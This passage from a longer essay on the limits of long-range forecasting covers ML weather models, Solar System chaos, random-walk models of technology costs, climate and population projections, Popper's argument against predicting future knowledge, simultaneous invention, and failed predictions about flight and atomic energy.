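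The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere. If the adjustments corrected such errors, then large weather systems are predictable for at least a month, and forecasts fall short of that because forecasters don't know today's weather accurately enough. For the longest forecasts, the starting states contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather sequences they had to reproduce, which makes it less likely that the researchers simply fitted the answer.

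The adjustments may also have made up for faults in GraphCast itself, which is harder to rule out. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a model built by Huawei, the average improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast that day. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast instead. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so the improvement alone is not enough to tell whether the measurements or the model had been wrong. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it helped both models, which narrowed the gap between the two models' gains from 64% to 10%.

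Such models may also be poor guides to how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted, because they lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast features of the weather. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in steps of different lengths. In the version with 24-hour steps, small errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grew rapidly, as they do in models built from physics, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, are also poor at reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors.

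Vonich and Hakim interpret the missing butterfly effect differently. Their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the same model, so they suggest that small-scale errors may only weakly influence large weather systems. Even if they are right, nobody yet knows how to find the better starting states before the weather happens. The practical limit remains about ten days, but it is less certain than it was a few years ago that the natural limit is only slightly longer.

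### Planets

The planets are chaotic too, but their errors take millions of years to matter. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, reports that an error in a planet's position grows about tenfold every ten million years:

$$e(t) = e_0 \times 10^{\,t/10 \text{ million years}}$$

An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows tenfold every ten million years. After 100 million years it reaches 150 million kilometres, roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and astronomers can no longer predict which side of the Sun the Earth will be on. Measuring the initial position a thousand times more accurately, to within 1.5 centimetres, would extend the forecast by only 30 million years.

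Yet astronomers can say a good deal about the Solar System billions of years from now. Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years, each from a starting point that agreed with current measurements. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became much more elongated, and in many of those Mercury hit Venus or the Sun. In the other 99%, the planets stayed in orbits much like those of the recent past.

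No one can usefully forecast where the Earth will be on a given date more than 100 million years from now, but it will very likely still be orbiting at about its present distance. This second forecast covers an outcome class that includes nearly all the simulated paths, just as many different price histories for solar paint end at similar prices.

Because individual paths become unpredictable so early, astronomers test their methods on whole sets of simulations. *Mean-element Parareal* (2026) compares a new, faster way of calculating orbits with a standard one. Over a billion years, the maximum eccentricity of Mercury's orbit (how elongated it is, with 0 being a circle) averaged 0.316 with the new method and 0.324 with the standard one. The difference is within the margin of error, even though individual paths stop being comparable after about 100 million years.

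Errors can grow in different ways within the same system. In the solar system, errors in the planets' predicted positions grow exponentially. Over periods longer than 500 million years, however, the shapes of the inner planets' orbits behave more like random walks, while the shapes of the outer planets' orbits stay within nearly fixed bounds. How far ahead astronomers can forecast therefore depends on the planet and the property they are forecasting.

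The risk to Mercury is also uneven over time. *AI can identify Solar System instability billions of years in advance* (2024) cites a risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the next two billion years. If the 1% risk over five billion years were spread evenly, the risk for the first two billion would be about 0.4%, or 40 times as much.

All these figures depend on having the right model. When Laskar left out general relativity, which slightly changes how Mercury's orbit turns, the chance of a collision within five billion years rose from 1% to about 60%. Most earlier studies had also left out passing stars. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, included them and found that they raise the odds of instability for Mercury by 50% to 80%. They put the Earth's chance of colliding with another planet or being thrown out of its orbit at about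 0.2%. The general pattern still holds in almost every simulation, but most earlier studies had missed a large part of the risk to Mercury, even though the Solar System is one of the best-understood systems in physics. Running more simulations without passing stars would not have revealed the omission.

### Technology costs

Forecasters have no equations like Newton's for the price of a solar panel, so they have to work from past prices. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) illustrates the problem with three ways of making electricity. The price of solar panels fell from $256 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. Nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive over roughly the same period. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no long-term trend. Anyone who expects all three patterns to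 continue has to explain why they should not reverse.

Farmer and Lafond treat the price of a technology as a random walk with drift. Every year, the logarithm of the price changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random surprise of typical size *K*. A *K* of 0.15 means that a typical surprise moves the price by about 15%. The effects of a surprise are permanent. If a shortage makes solar panels 15% more expensive than expected this year, the model predicts that prices will fall at the usual rate from that higher level.

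Forecasts go wrong in this model for two reasons. Surprises accumulate, and since they are independent, their variances add up to *K*²τ after τ years. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from the last *m* yearly changes. Her estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and she repeats the same mistake in every year of the forecast, so it contributes *K*²τ²/*m*. In total, the variance of the error is

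$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

With ten past changes, the variance is *K*²(10 + 100/10) = 20*K*² at ten years and *K*²(20 + 400/10) = 60*K*² at 20 years. Doubling the horizon triples the variance, and the typical error, which is its square root, grows by a factor of about 1.7. A longer record helps most with distant forecasts. With 40 past changes instead of ten, the variance at 20 years would halve to 30*K*².

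Suppose solar paint costs €100 a tub and its price has been falling by about 10% a year with a *K* of 0.15, the values that Farmer and Lafond found for solar panels. A forecaster with ten past changes gets these results:

| | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | €37 | €14 |
| Range with about a two-thirds chance of being right | €19 to €72 | €4 to €43 |
| Chance that the paint costs more than today | 7% | 4% |

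The forecaster knows less about the price at 20 years than at ten, because the top of her range is ten times the bottom at 20 years and only four times at ten. But she can be more confident that the price will have fallen, because the expected fall in the logarithm of the price doubles between the two dates while the typical error grows only 1.7 times.

### Testing the random walk

To test their formula, Farmer and Lafond collected prices for 66 technologies, including transistors, plastics, beer and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each one, they repeatedly used only six years of prices to forecast later prices in the data. This produced 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead.

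The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explain the gap by assuming that surprises are correlated rather than independent, so a year of unexpectedly high prices tends to be followed by another. They found that a correlation parameter of 0.63 matched the errors at almost every horizon. With that correction, the variance in the solar paint example rises from 20*K*² to about 35*K*² at ten years, and from 60*K*² to about 108*K*² at 20 years. The chance that the paint costs more than it does today becomes about 13% at ten years and 10% at 20, so the forecaster is still more confident about the direction of the price at the longer horizon.

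The correction is less certain than the general shape of the growth. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it fitted the forecast errors, but they got about 0.25 when they estimated the parameter directly from the price records. The records are too short to determine which value is right.

The 20-year result also depends on few technologies. Only nine of the 53 records cover the 26 years that a 20-year test requires. They yield 121 forecasts at that horizon, 54 of them for the price of American milk. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight doesn't change their overall results much, but equal weighting still leaves only nine technologies at 20 years.

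They also used the full price records to decide which technologies were improving, and excluded those that were not, such as nuclear power. A forecaster in the past would not have had those records and might have expected nuclear power to become cheaper. The test therefore shows how well trends continue among technologies that did improve. An investor has a harder task because they must also judge which technologies will improve.

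Faster progress was also less predictable. Transistors became roughly 40% cheaper each year, with a *K* of 0.24, while milk became 2% cheaper each year, with a *K* of 0.02. Using 33 past changes in the cost of solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Errors that stop growing

In a random walk, nothing pulls a price back after a surprise. Other quantities do return towards an average, which statisticians call mean reversion. An unusually hot July, for example, tells us little about how far from normal the July ten years later will be. Suppose that a fraction *r* of each year's deviation from the average persists into the next year, and that fresh surprises of typical size *K* arrive every year. If the forecaster knows the average and *r*, the variance of her error at a horizon of τ years is

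$$K^2 \times \frac{1 - r^{2\tau}}{1 - r^2}$$

As the horizon lengthens, the top of the fraction approaches 1 and the variance approaches a ceiling of *K*²/(1 − *r*²). If 80% of each deviation persists, the ceiling is about 2.8*K*², and the variance has almost reached it after ten years.

The next table compares squared errors under the different laws. The figures for the two random walks and for mean reversion are multiples of *K*². The last column shows the squared error for an error that doubles every year, as a multiple of its first-year value.

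| Years ahead | Mean reversion (80% persists) | Random walk, drift known | Random walk, drift estimated from ten changes | Chaotic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 256 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 10 | 20 | 262,144 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 20 | 60 | 275 billion |

In a real chaotic system, the error would reach its maximum long before the bottom of the last column. A forecaster also has to know which law applies, because if she wrongly assumes mean reversion, she will report far too little uncertainty at 20 years.

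It can be hard to tell from price data whether forecast errors will keep growing. Coal looks mean-reverting because its price has stayed within a factor of three for so long, but Farmer and Lafond note that the record is also consistent with a random walk without drift, whose errors would keep growing. For technologies that were getting cheaper, they found that a random walk gave better forecasts on average than a fixed trend line, especially at short horizons. Earlier researchers had often assumed that prices vary around a fixed trend, in which case surprises do not accumulate.

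### Trends against experts

Simple trends have also done well against expert opinion. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared earlier forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. Experts made some of the forecasts. The others extended past data by assuming either that costs fall at a steady rate over time (a general form of Moore's law) or that they fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles (Wright's law). The trend methods' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs more often.

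Which trend a forecaster extends seems to matter less. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so combining them would add little protection against a surprise.

Both the experts and the trend methods underestimated progress for almost all six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces. Such a change can make many forecasts wrong at once, so six technologies in one target year provide much less evidence than six independent tests. The experts may not have become more cautious, since their ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than those of the trend methods.

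The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, made the same mistake with solar power. It repeatedly expected yearly installations of solar panels to level off, but they kept rising. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that traditional models of energy and the economy have tended to underestimate how fast renewable technologies would spread and to overestimate their costs.

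A forecaster could not fix this by always expecting faster progress. Farmer and Lafond point out that American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. In their own test, progress beyond 11 years was slightly slower than the trends implied.

### Population and climate

World population, the standard case for extending a trend, has far more inertia than the price of a technology. In 1958, the United Nations projected that the world would have about 6.3 billion people in 2000. The actual number was about 6.1 billion, so the projection was a few percent too high after 42 years. A forecast of no change would have given 2.9 billion. One good projection doesn't establish a track record, though, and a world total can look accurate because errors for different countries cancel out. Inertia also helps less in longer forecasts. Most of the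 people who will be alive in 2100 have not been born, so a forecast for that year depends heavily on how many children people choose to have.

Climate projections reach decades ahead even though weather forecasts fail within weeks. A climate model calculates how the average changes when greenhouse gases trap more heat, which doesn't require predicting whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day in 2050. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared projections from models published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed temperatures.

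To make these projections, modellers had to assume how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people would release, then calculate how much warming it would cause. If emissions turned out lower than assumed, a projection could be too warm even if its physics was right. When Hausfather and colleagues corrected for such differences, the number of consistent projections rose to 14 of 17. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, extended the comparison with observed temperatures to 2020 in *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* and found that past projections remained broadly consistent with them.

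The early projections deserve more credit than the later ones because a simple rule would not have matched them. In 1970 the world had not warmed for about three decades, so a forecast of no change or of a continued trend would have missed the warming that followed. By 2007 a forecaster could have done quite well by extending the recent trend. The modellers could foresee a change of direction because they understood its cause. Farmer and Lafond's method cannot do this because it uses only past prices.

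### Where the records run out

All these measurements are of quantities that have long records or can be calculated from known laws. Meteorologists can estimate how fast errors grow by running a good model of the atmosphere twice from slightly different starting points. Nobody has a comparable model of politics or invention, so nobody can say how long a small event in history takes to change everything that follows. The effect may take a few years to change who is president and centuries to change the size of the world's population.

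The cost records also over-represent technologies that lasted. A product that never leaves the laboratory has no market price, and one that fails after two years leaves too short a record to test. Farmer and Lafond can therefore estimate how a technology's price will change if it keeps improving, but not how many promising technologies fail early.

Their test does include some breaks in trend, which made the average errors larger. But a forecaster can't tell from an average over past breaks whether her own technology is about to have one. Gambhir (2021) lists shortages of materials and fundamental limits to efficiency among the things that could stop costs from falling as they have. The 12% physical cap on solar paint imagined earlier would be such a limit, and a forecaster who looked only at past progress might not notice it until progress stopped.

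The formula can't be used for a technology with no past data. In practice the forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same data, and the formula then works only if she has more than three yearly changes. When solar paint first goes on sale, she will have none. She can borrow figures from other coatings or ask people who know the chemistry. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes that expert opinion is often the only information available about emerging technologies, although it was less accurate than model-based forecasts where Meng and colleagues could compare the two.

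## Whether future inventions can be foreseen at all

A forecaster without price records cannot extend a trend, and her task is even harder if the invention she is asked about has not yet been made. The philosopher Karl Popper thought it was logically impossible to predict such inventions, which would mean that better data and models could not help.

### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that social scientists can discover the laws or trends of history and use them to predict where humanity is heading. He had communism and fascism in mind, and he dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) to the victims of people who believed in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the argument from Popper's preface and turns it against longtermism.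 It has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that yields predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

Popper considered the claim about scientific knowledge decisive and thought it convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." He also offered a proof, set out in full in *The Open Universe*, and credited the technique to the mathematician Alan Turing. He argued that no person or machine can work out its own future results before reaching them, because working them out would already be reaching them. He applied this to communities of scientists as well as to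 individuals.

Popper's view differs from Pinker's tree of branching events, in which confidence shrinks with every step. Popper holds that the content of a discovery is equally unpredictable whether it comes next week or next century.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre turned the argument into a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. By explaining the hub, the spokes and the rim, the predictor invents the wheel, so his prediction can no longer come true. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* has a similar example about someone in 1957 with a clear idea of how the internet would work.

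### What the logic rules out

The wheel suits this story because it is so simple that describing it is most of the work of inventing it. Solar paint, by contrast, is easy to describe, but nobody in the imaginary world of 2026 can make it. Television was similar. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted it without understanding how to build a set. They could forecast it because they knew what it would do.

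Popper's proof also allows probabilistic forecasts. Suppose a computer needs a day to find out whether a certain 10,000-digit number is prime. The operator can't know the answer today unless she finds a faster method, in which case she has made the discovery sooner. But she knows that about one in 23,000 numbers of that length is prime, and that she will have the answer tomorrow.

When a critic raised a similar example about a coin toss, Masrani replied that we can predict only that we will have some knowledge, not what it will be. Physicists can likewise expect to unify quantum mechanics with general relativity one day without being able to describe the theory. The reply is fair, but Masrani concedes most of what a technology forecaster needs, because someone can predict that shops will sell solar paint by 2050 without describing its chemistry.

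A Mises Wire article objects to Popper's argument itself. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know and we do not, then we lack all of it by definition. But the definition doesn't establish whether any such knowledge is coming, how much there will be, or how much it will matter. The article accepts that there will be a great deal of it, but on the basis of past surprises rather than logic alone. Official reports that missed major inventions support that conclusion.

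Popper ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it. He thought economists could still predict that certain developments would take place under certain conditions. How much new knowledge affects the outcome varies from forecast to forecast.

### Uranium in 1900

David Deutsch argued in the dialogue with Pinker that Walker hosted that a truly creative machine could not be confined in advance to a fixed list of subjects. He imagined asking somebody in 1900 what knowledge people would need to produce as much electricity as they wanted in 2000. Physicists had just discovered radioactivity and knew that it involved a lot of energy, but Deutsch says nobody would have answered that the solution lay in the properties of the uranium atom. A machine unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

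This is a convincing warning against planning research too narrowly. But a forecaster in 1900 didn't need to foresee uranium's use as a fuel to predict that electricity would be plentiful in 2000, because plentiful electricity was an outcome class with several routes to it. Nuclear plants supplied only about a sixth of the world's electricity in 2000. Most of the rest came from burning fuel and damming rivers, which engineers were already doing in 1900.

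The chemist Frederick Soddy saw the potential value of atomic energy without knowing whether anyone would ever be able to use it. In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), he told his readers that a ton of uranium held enough energy to light London for a year, if someone could control it. He had no idea how to do so, and chemists in Berlin did not find out that uranium atoms can split until 1938.

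Anyone in 1900 who tried to forecast relations between the great powers in 2000 would have gone badly wrong without foreseeing nuclear weapons. Yet the discovery of nuclear fission, which changed war enormously, made only a modest difference to the supply of electricity. So a forecaster has to ask how much her claim depends on things that nobody knows yet, and she can only guess at the answer.

### Laws and trends

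Masrani's critics included Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel granted that Popper might be right about "prediction" in some technical sense, but he doubted that this sense mattered for making plans. He gave the example of climate change, where the damage in 2100 will depend on batteries, nuclear fusion, carbon capture and how people adapt, all of which depend on future knowledge. Nobody concludes that governments should therefore ignore the climate. Daniel thought the dangers of AI were harder to forecast than the climate, but only in degree. In both cases, people can say what will happen if a trend continues.

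Masrani answered that climate forecasts rest on laws, while AI forecasts rest on trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, but trends can stop or reverse at any time. Popper considered mistaking trends for laws to be historicism's central mistake, since a historicist can't imagine the conditions under which his favorite trend would disappear.

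Masrani's distinction is a good one, but climate forecasts fall on both sides of it. Physical laws connect carbon dioxide to warming, but no law determines how much carbon dioxide people will release. A forecast of the actual temperature in 2100 therefore also needs a guess about human behavior, and Daniel is right that planners make such guesses anyway.

Trends also vary in how far anyone can rely on them. Masrani objects to carrying an extrapolation arbitrarily far, not to every extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology prices, for example, allow for errors that grow with the horizon. But their evidence ends at 20 years, and the longtermist estimates that Masrani attacks multiply population figures over as many as a hundred billion centuries, so his objection to those estimates is well founded.

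His argument is weaker when he gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly what people can across most subjects.) The prediction might be false or overconfident, but Popper's logic doesn't make it nonsense, because it only sets a date for a kind of outcome and doesn't describe the discoveries that would lead to it.

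Anders Sandberg, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, addressed the dispute in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society in January 2021. He discussed where Popper's critique "overshoots its goal" and how students of very long-range history could make claims that evidence might refute. Popper held that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. "No spacecraft will ever travel faster than light" meets this standard because a single spacecraft that did so would refute it, whereas "Humanity will one day flourish among the stars" does not.

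### Inventions made more than once

Another answer to Popper from long-range forecasters is that many inventions don't depend on any one inventor's idea. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Without Bell, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time.

Sociologists have collected cases of simultaneous invention for a century. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) says the list covers 1420 to 1901 and quotes their question about one case: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 examples by 1961.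 Merton also noticed that scholars had independently arrived at the idea of multiple discovery many times since the early nineteenth century.

Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the law professor Mark Lemley cited surveys of hundreds of significant technologies and concluded that two or more teams had invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. The exceptions often came from an accident or a failed experiment.

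Nassim Taleb takes nearly the opposite view in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*. He writes that almost no discovery or notable technology "came from design and planning" and recommends as much tinkering as possible. But two people have often come up with the same important invention within months of each other, which would be odd if such inventions were mostly luck.

How often simultaneous invention occurred depends on what counts as the same invention. Ogburn and Thomas credit the steamboat to five men, including Jouffroy, whose boat ran in France in 1783, and Fulton, whose boat ran in New York in 1807. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects that Lemley wrongly assumed that simultaneous inventors had the same thing and that one version could replace another. In IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"*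 (2011), Howells and Katznelson argue that he got his facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt and others. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley defended his broader thesis that inventors build on one another's work while racing each other.

Even in science, sameness is a matter of degree. Journals sometimes print two teams' papers side by side so that the teams can share the credit, but a researcher who studies such pairs told INSEAD Knowledge that some are more alike than others, as with human twins.

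A patent court must consider these differences to decide who owns what, but a forecaster may not need to. Someone who predicted in 1870 that people would soon talk over wires would have been right whether the telephone was Bell's or Gray's. If she had predicted the exact design of the transmitter, the difference between the two would have mattered a great deal.

### How likely is a second inventor?

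We can't tell from lists of famous cases how common multiple discovery is, because nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries made by only one person. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that covered whole fields. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% reported that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy assumes they were halfway through their projects on average, which gives a risk of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database, more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins. Among American patents, the figure was only about 0.02%.

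These rates are for typical papers and patents, and most of those are unimportant. Important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the biology data drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy therefore considers what would happen if the yearly chance that somebody else makes a discovery were 10% for an important idea and 2% or 3% for an ordinary one. The formula for cumulative risk gives the chance that someone will have made it by a certain time:

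| Yearly chance of discovery | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 72% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

If a discovery has a 2.5% chance of being made each year, a forecaster can be 92% confident that someone will make it within a century. But a range of dates with a 90% chance of including the discovery would run from about 2 to 118 years from now. The yearly chance may also rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall as researchers lose interest.

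Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance nobody expected, because few people are looking for them. Deutsch makes a similar point about uranium. Forecasters can most safely expect inventions that many people already want, and will tend to miss the others.

Simultaneous invention is also limited as evidence about the long run. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes Potter's explanation that inventors converge because they face the same problems and draw on the same pool of technology. Bell and Gray both started from the telegraph. Their race suggests that the telephone would have been invented without Bell, but not that it would have been invented if the nineteenth century had gone differently. Ogburn and Thomas believed that inventions were inevitable once the preconditions were in place, as the electric railroad was once railroads and electric motors existed. But a forecaster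 in 1700 had neither, and Ogburn and Thomas also thought that inventions were unknowable in advance.

A better test is to compare communities that had little contact, and Clancy describes two cases. During the First World War, scientists on opposite sides largely lost access to each other's journals, and the subjects of their papers drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialties. After the Cold War ended, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. The details of the research clearly diverged, but it is less clear whether the most important results did, because some of them crossed the Iron Curtain and others may have been discovered twice.

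There are signs that separate societies converge on similar inventions over thousands of years. People in the Americas developed farming and writing independently of Eurasia, though at different times and with different crops and scripts. However, two hemispheres are a very small sample.

### What physical law allows

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalizes the idea of convergence in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His "technological completion conjecture" is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular products, so it would cover cheap electricity from the surface of a house without implying that the electricity will come from paint.

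Bostrom calls it a conjecture because it could be false. Some technologies might be consistent with physics but too difficult for anyone ever to develop. People might also permanently reject a technology. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but there is still no confirmed case of anyone cloning a person. A defender of the conjecture could say that 30 years is not long enough, and could still say so after 300. The conjecture is therefore as hard to refute as a possibility claim, and it is of little use for predicting what the world will be like in 2100.

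It does give forecasters a reason to ask what is physically possible, as in Drexler's exploratory engineering. Drexler's example, Tsiolkovsky, was a Russian schoolteacher who published his work on space travel by rocket in 1903. He showed how much speed a rocket gains from burning its fuel:

$$\Delta v = u \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ is the mass of the rocket with its fuel, and *m*₁ is its mass without it. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. A gunpowder rocket has an exhaust speed of roughly 1 kilometre per second, so it would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much at launch as it does empty, which is hopeless. Tsiolkovsky proposed liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second in modern engines. That lowers the ratio to about 8.5, which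 makes reaching orbit difficult but plausible.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Tsiolkovsky could not have used the equation to predict that this would take 54 years. The rocket also did not closely resemble his 1903 design, since it burned kerosene instead of hydrogen and had four boosters that dropped away in flight. Its engineers had designed it as a missile to carry a hydrogen bomb, which relied on physics that nobody knew in 1903. Spaceflight was therefore foreseeable, but its date depended partly on an unforeseeable discovery.

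Tsiolkovsky is also a favorable example, because people would be less likely to remember him if nobody had built the rockets. Sandberg has tried to apply the same approach to much larger projects. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he discussed his planned book *Grand Futures*, about what living things might accomplish within the laws of physics. Such work can show the limits of what is possible, but not which possibilities anyone will choose to pursue.

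### Hanson's forecasts from economics

Robin Hanson thinks forecasters can say something about effects too. His method is to assume that a technology exists and use standard theory to work out what follows. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumes that engineers will learn to scan human brains and run working copies of them on computers. He argues from standard economics that if anyone can cheaply copy a skilled worker, and employers and copies compete freely, the supply of workers will grow until wages fall to about the cost of running another copy. Hanson needs to know roughly what such copies could do and what they would cost, but not how the scanner works.

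An economist in 2026 can apply the same reasoning to solar paint without knowing any chemistry. If any manufacturer can enter the market, competition will push the price of a tub toward the cost of making it. If half the houses in Spain have a coat, there will be a glut of electricity at noon, and its price at that hour will fall. The next coat will then be worth less to its owner, and a battery will be worth more.

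These are conditional predictions of the sort Popper accepted, and they are only as reliable as the condition and the theory. The paint may never work, or the government may fix the price of electricity. Hanson's copied workers might organize, or voters might outlaw copying, and a theory that economists tested on ordinary labor markets might not apply to minds that can be duplicated. Hanson also draws hundreds of conclusions about how the copies would live, so the book as a whole is a very detailed scenario. His method is more useful for predicting a few broad effects, such as the fall in wages, than for describing a whole society.

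Popper and Deutsch are right that a forecaster can't know the content of a discovery before someone makes it, and that some of the discoveries she leaves out will matter. But she can often predict a capability without knowing the discoveries behind it. If physics permits the capability, many people want it and research continues, she has good reason to expect that it will exist one day. She has much less evidence about when it will arrive and what form it will take, and its social effects can be hard to foresee even after it has been invented. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels and axles on small clay animals, but archaeologists have found no sign that anyone there built a cart.

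## Famous failures of technology forecasting

People who doubt long-range forecasts often cite experts who ruled out an invention that arrived soon afterwards or promised one that never came. Whether these cases support Pinker's branching argument depends on why each forecast failed.

### Powered flight, 1903

On 7 October 1903, a flying machine designed by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River at launch. Two days later, the New York Times mocked him in an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The editorial supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become a good flier, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. It concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might build a working flying machine in "from one million to ten million years", but didn't explain why they would need so much longer than birds. The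 Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial, as IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* points out.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb, one of the most eminent American scientists of his time, raised a problem of scale in *Is the Airship Coming?*, an article for McClure's Magazine in 1901. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. Newcomb concluded that "the first successful flyer will be the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

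Newcomb returned to the subject in the Independent on 22 October 1903. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints a passage in which he imagines a pilot who stays up only because of his speed, and asks, "How is he ever going to stop?" The Wrights flew and landed eight weeks later. Newcomb still included the essay in his 1906 book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, where he wrote that no combination of known materials, machines and forces would carry people long distances through the air, and that this was as certain as any physical fact. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reminded readers of that claim.

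Newcomb thought people might fly if somebody discovered a material a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way to reverse gravity. Even with this qualification, his forecast was wrong, because the Wrights flew using wood, cloth, wire and a small gasoline engine.

Newcomb's scaling law was correct, but it applies only to larger copies of the same design and doesn't determine the size at which flight becomes impossible. Otto Lilienthal's many glider flights in the 1890s had already shown that wings could carry a person. Newcomb also pictured a flat wing ten feet square, moving at a few hundred feet per second. Lift grows with wing area and with the square of speed, so a wing with five times the area needs only about 45% of the speed for the same lift. The Wrights' machine, which had roughly five times the area and curved wings that lifted better than flat ones, flew at about 50 feet per second.

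Newcomb doubted that flight would come partly because so many people had wanted it for so long. He believed that people seldom solve the problems they have studied longest, and that twentieth-century progress would come "along lines that no one can anticipate". Clancy's work on independent discovery suggests instead that an invention is more likely to arrive when many people are pursuing it.

### Atomic energy, 1933

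Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *Atomic Transmutation* (A. F., 1933), a report in the journal Nature, says he warned that hopes of getting power from atoms were "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a more careful version, in which he spoke only of what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Lists of failed predictions, such as The Irish Times' *Future imperfect*, tend to omit those limits.

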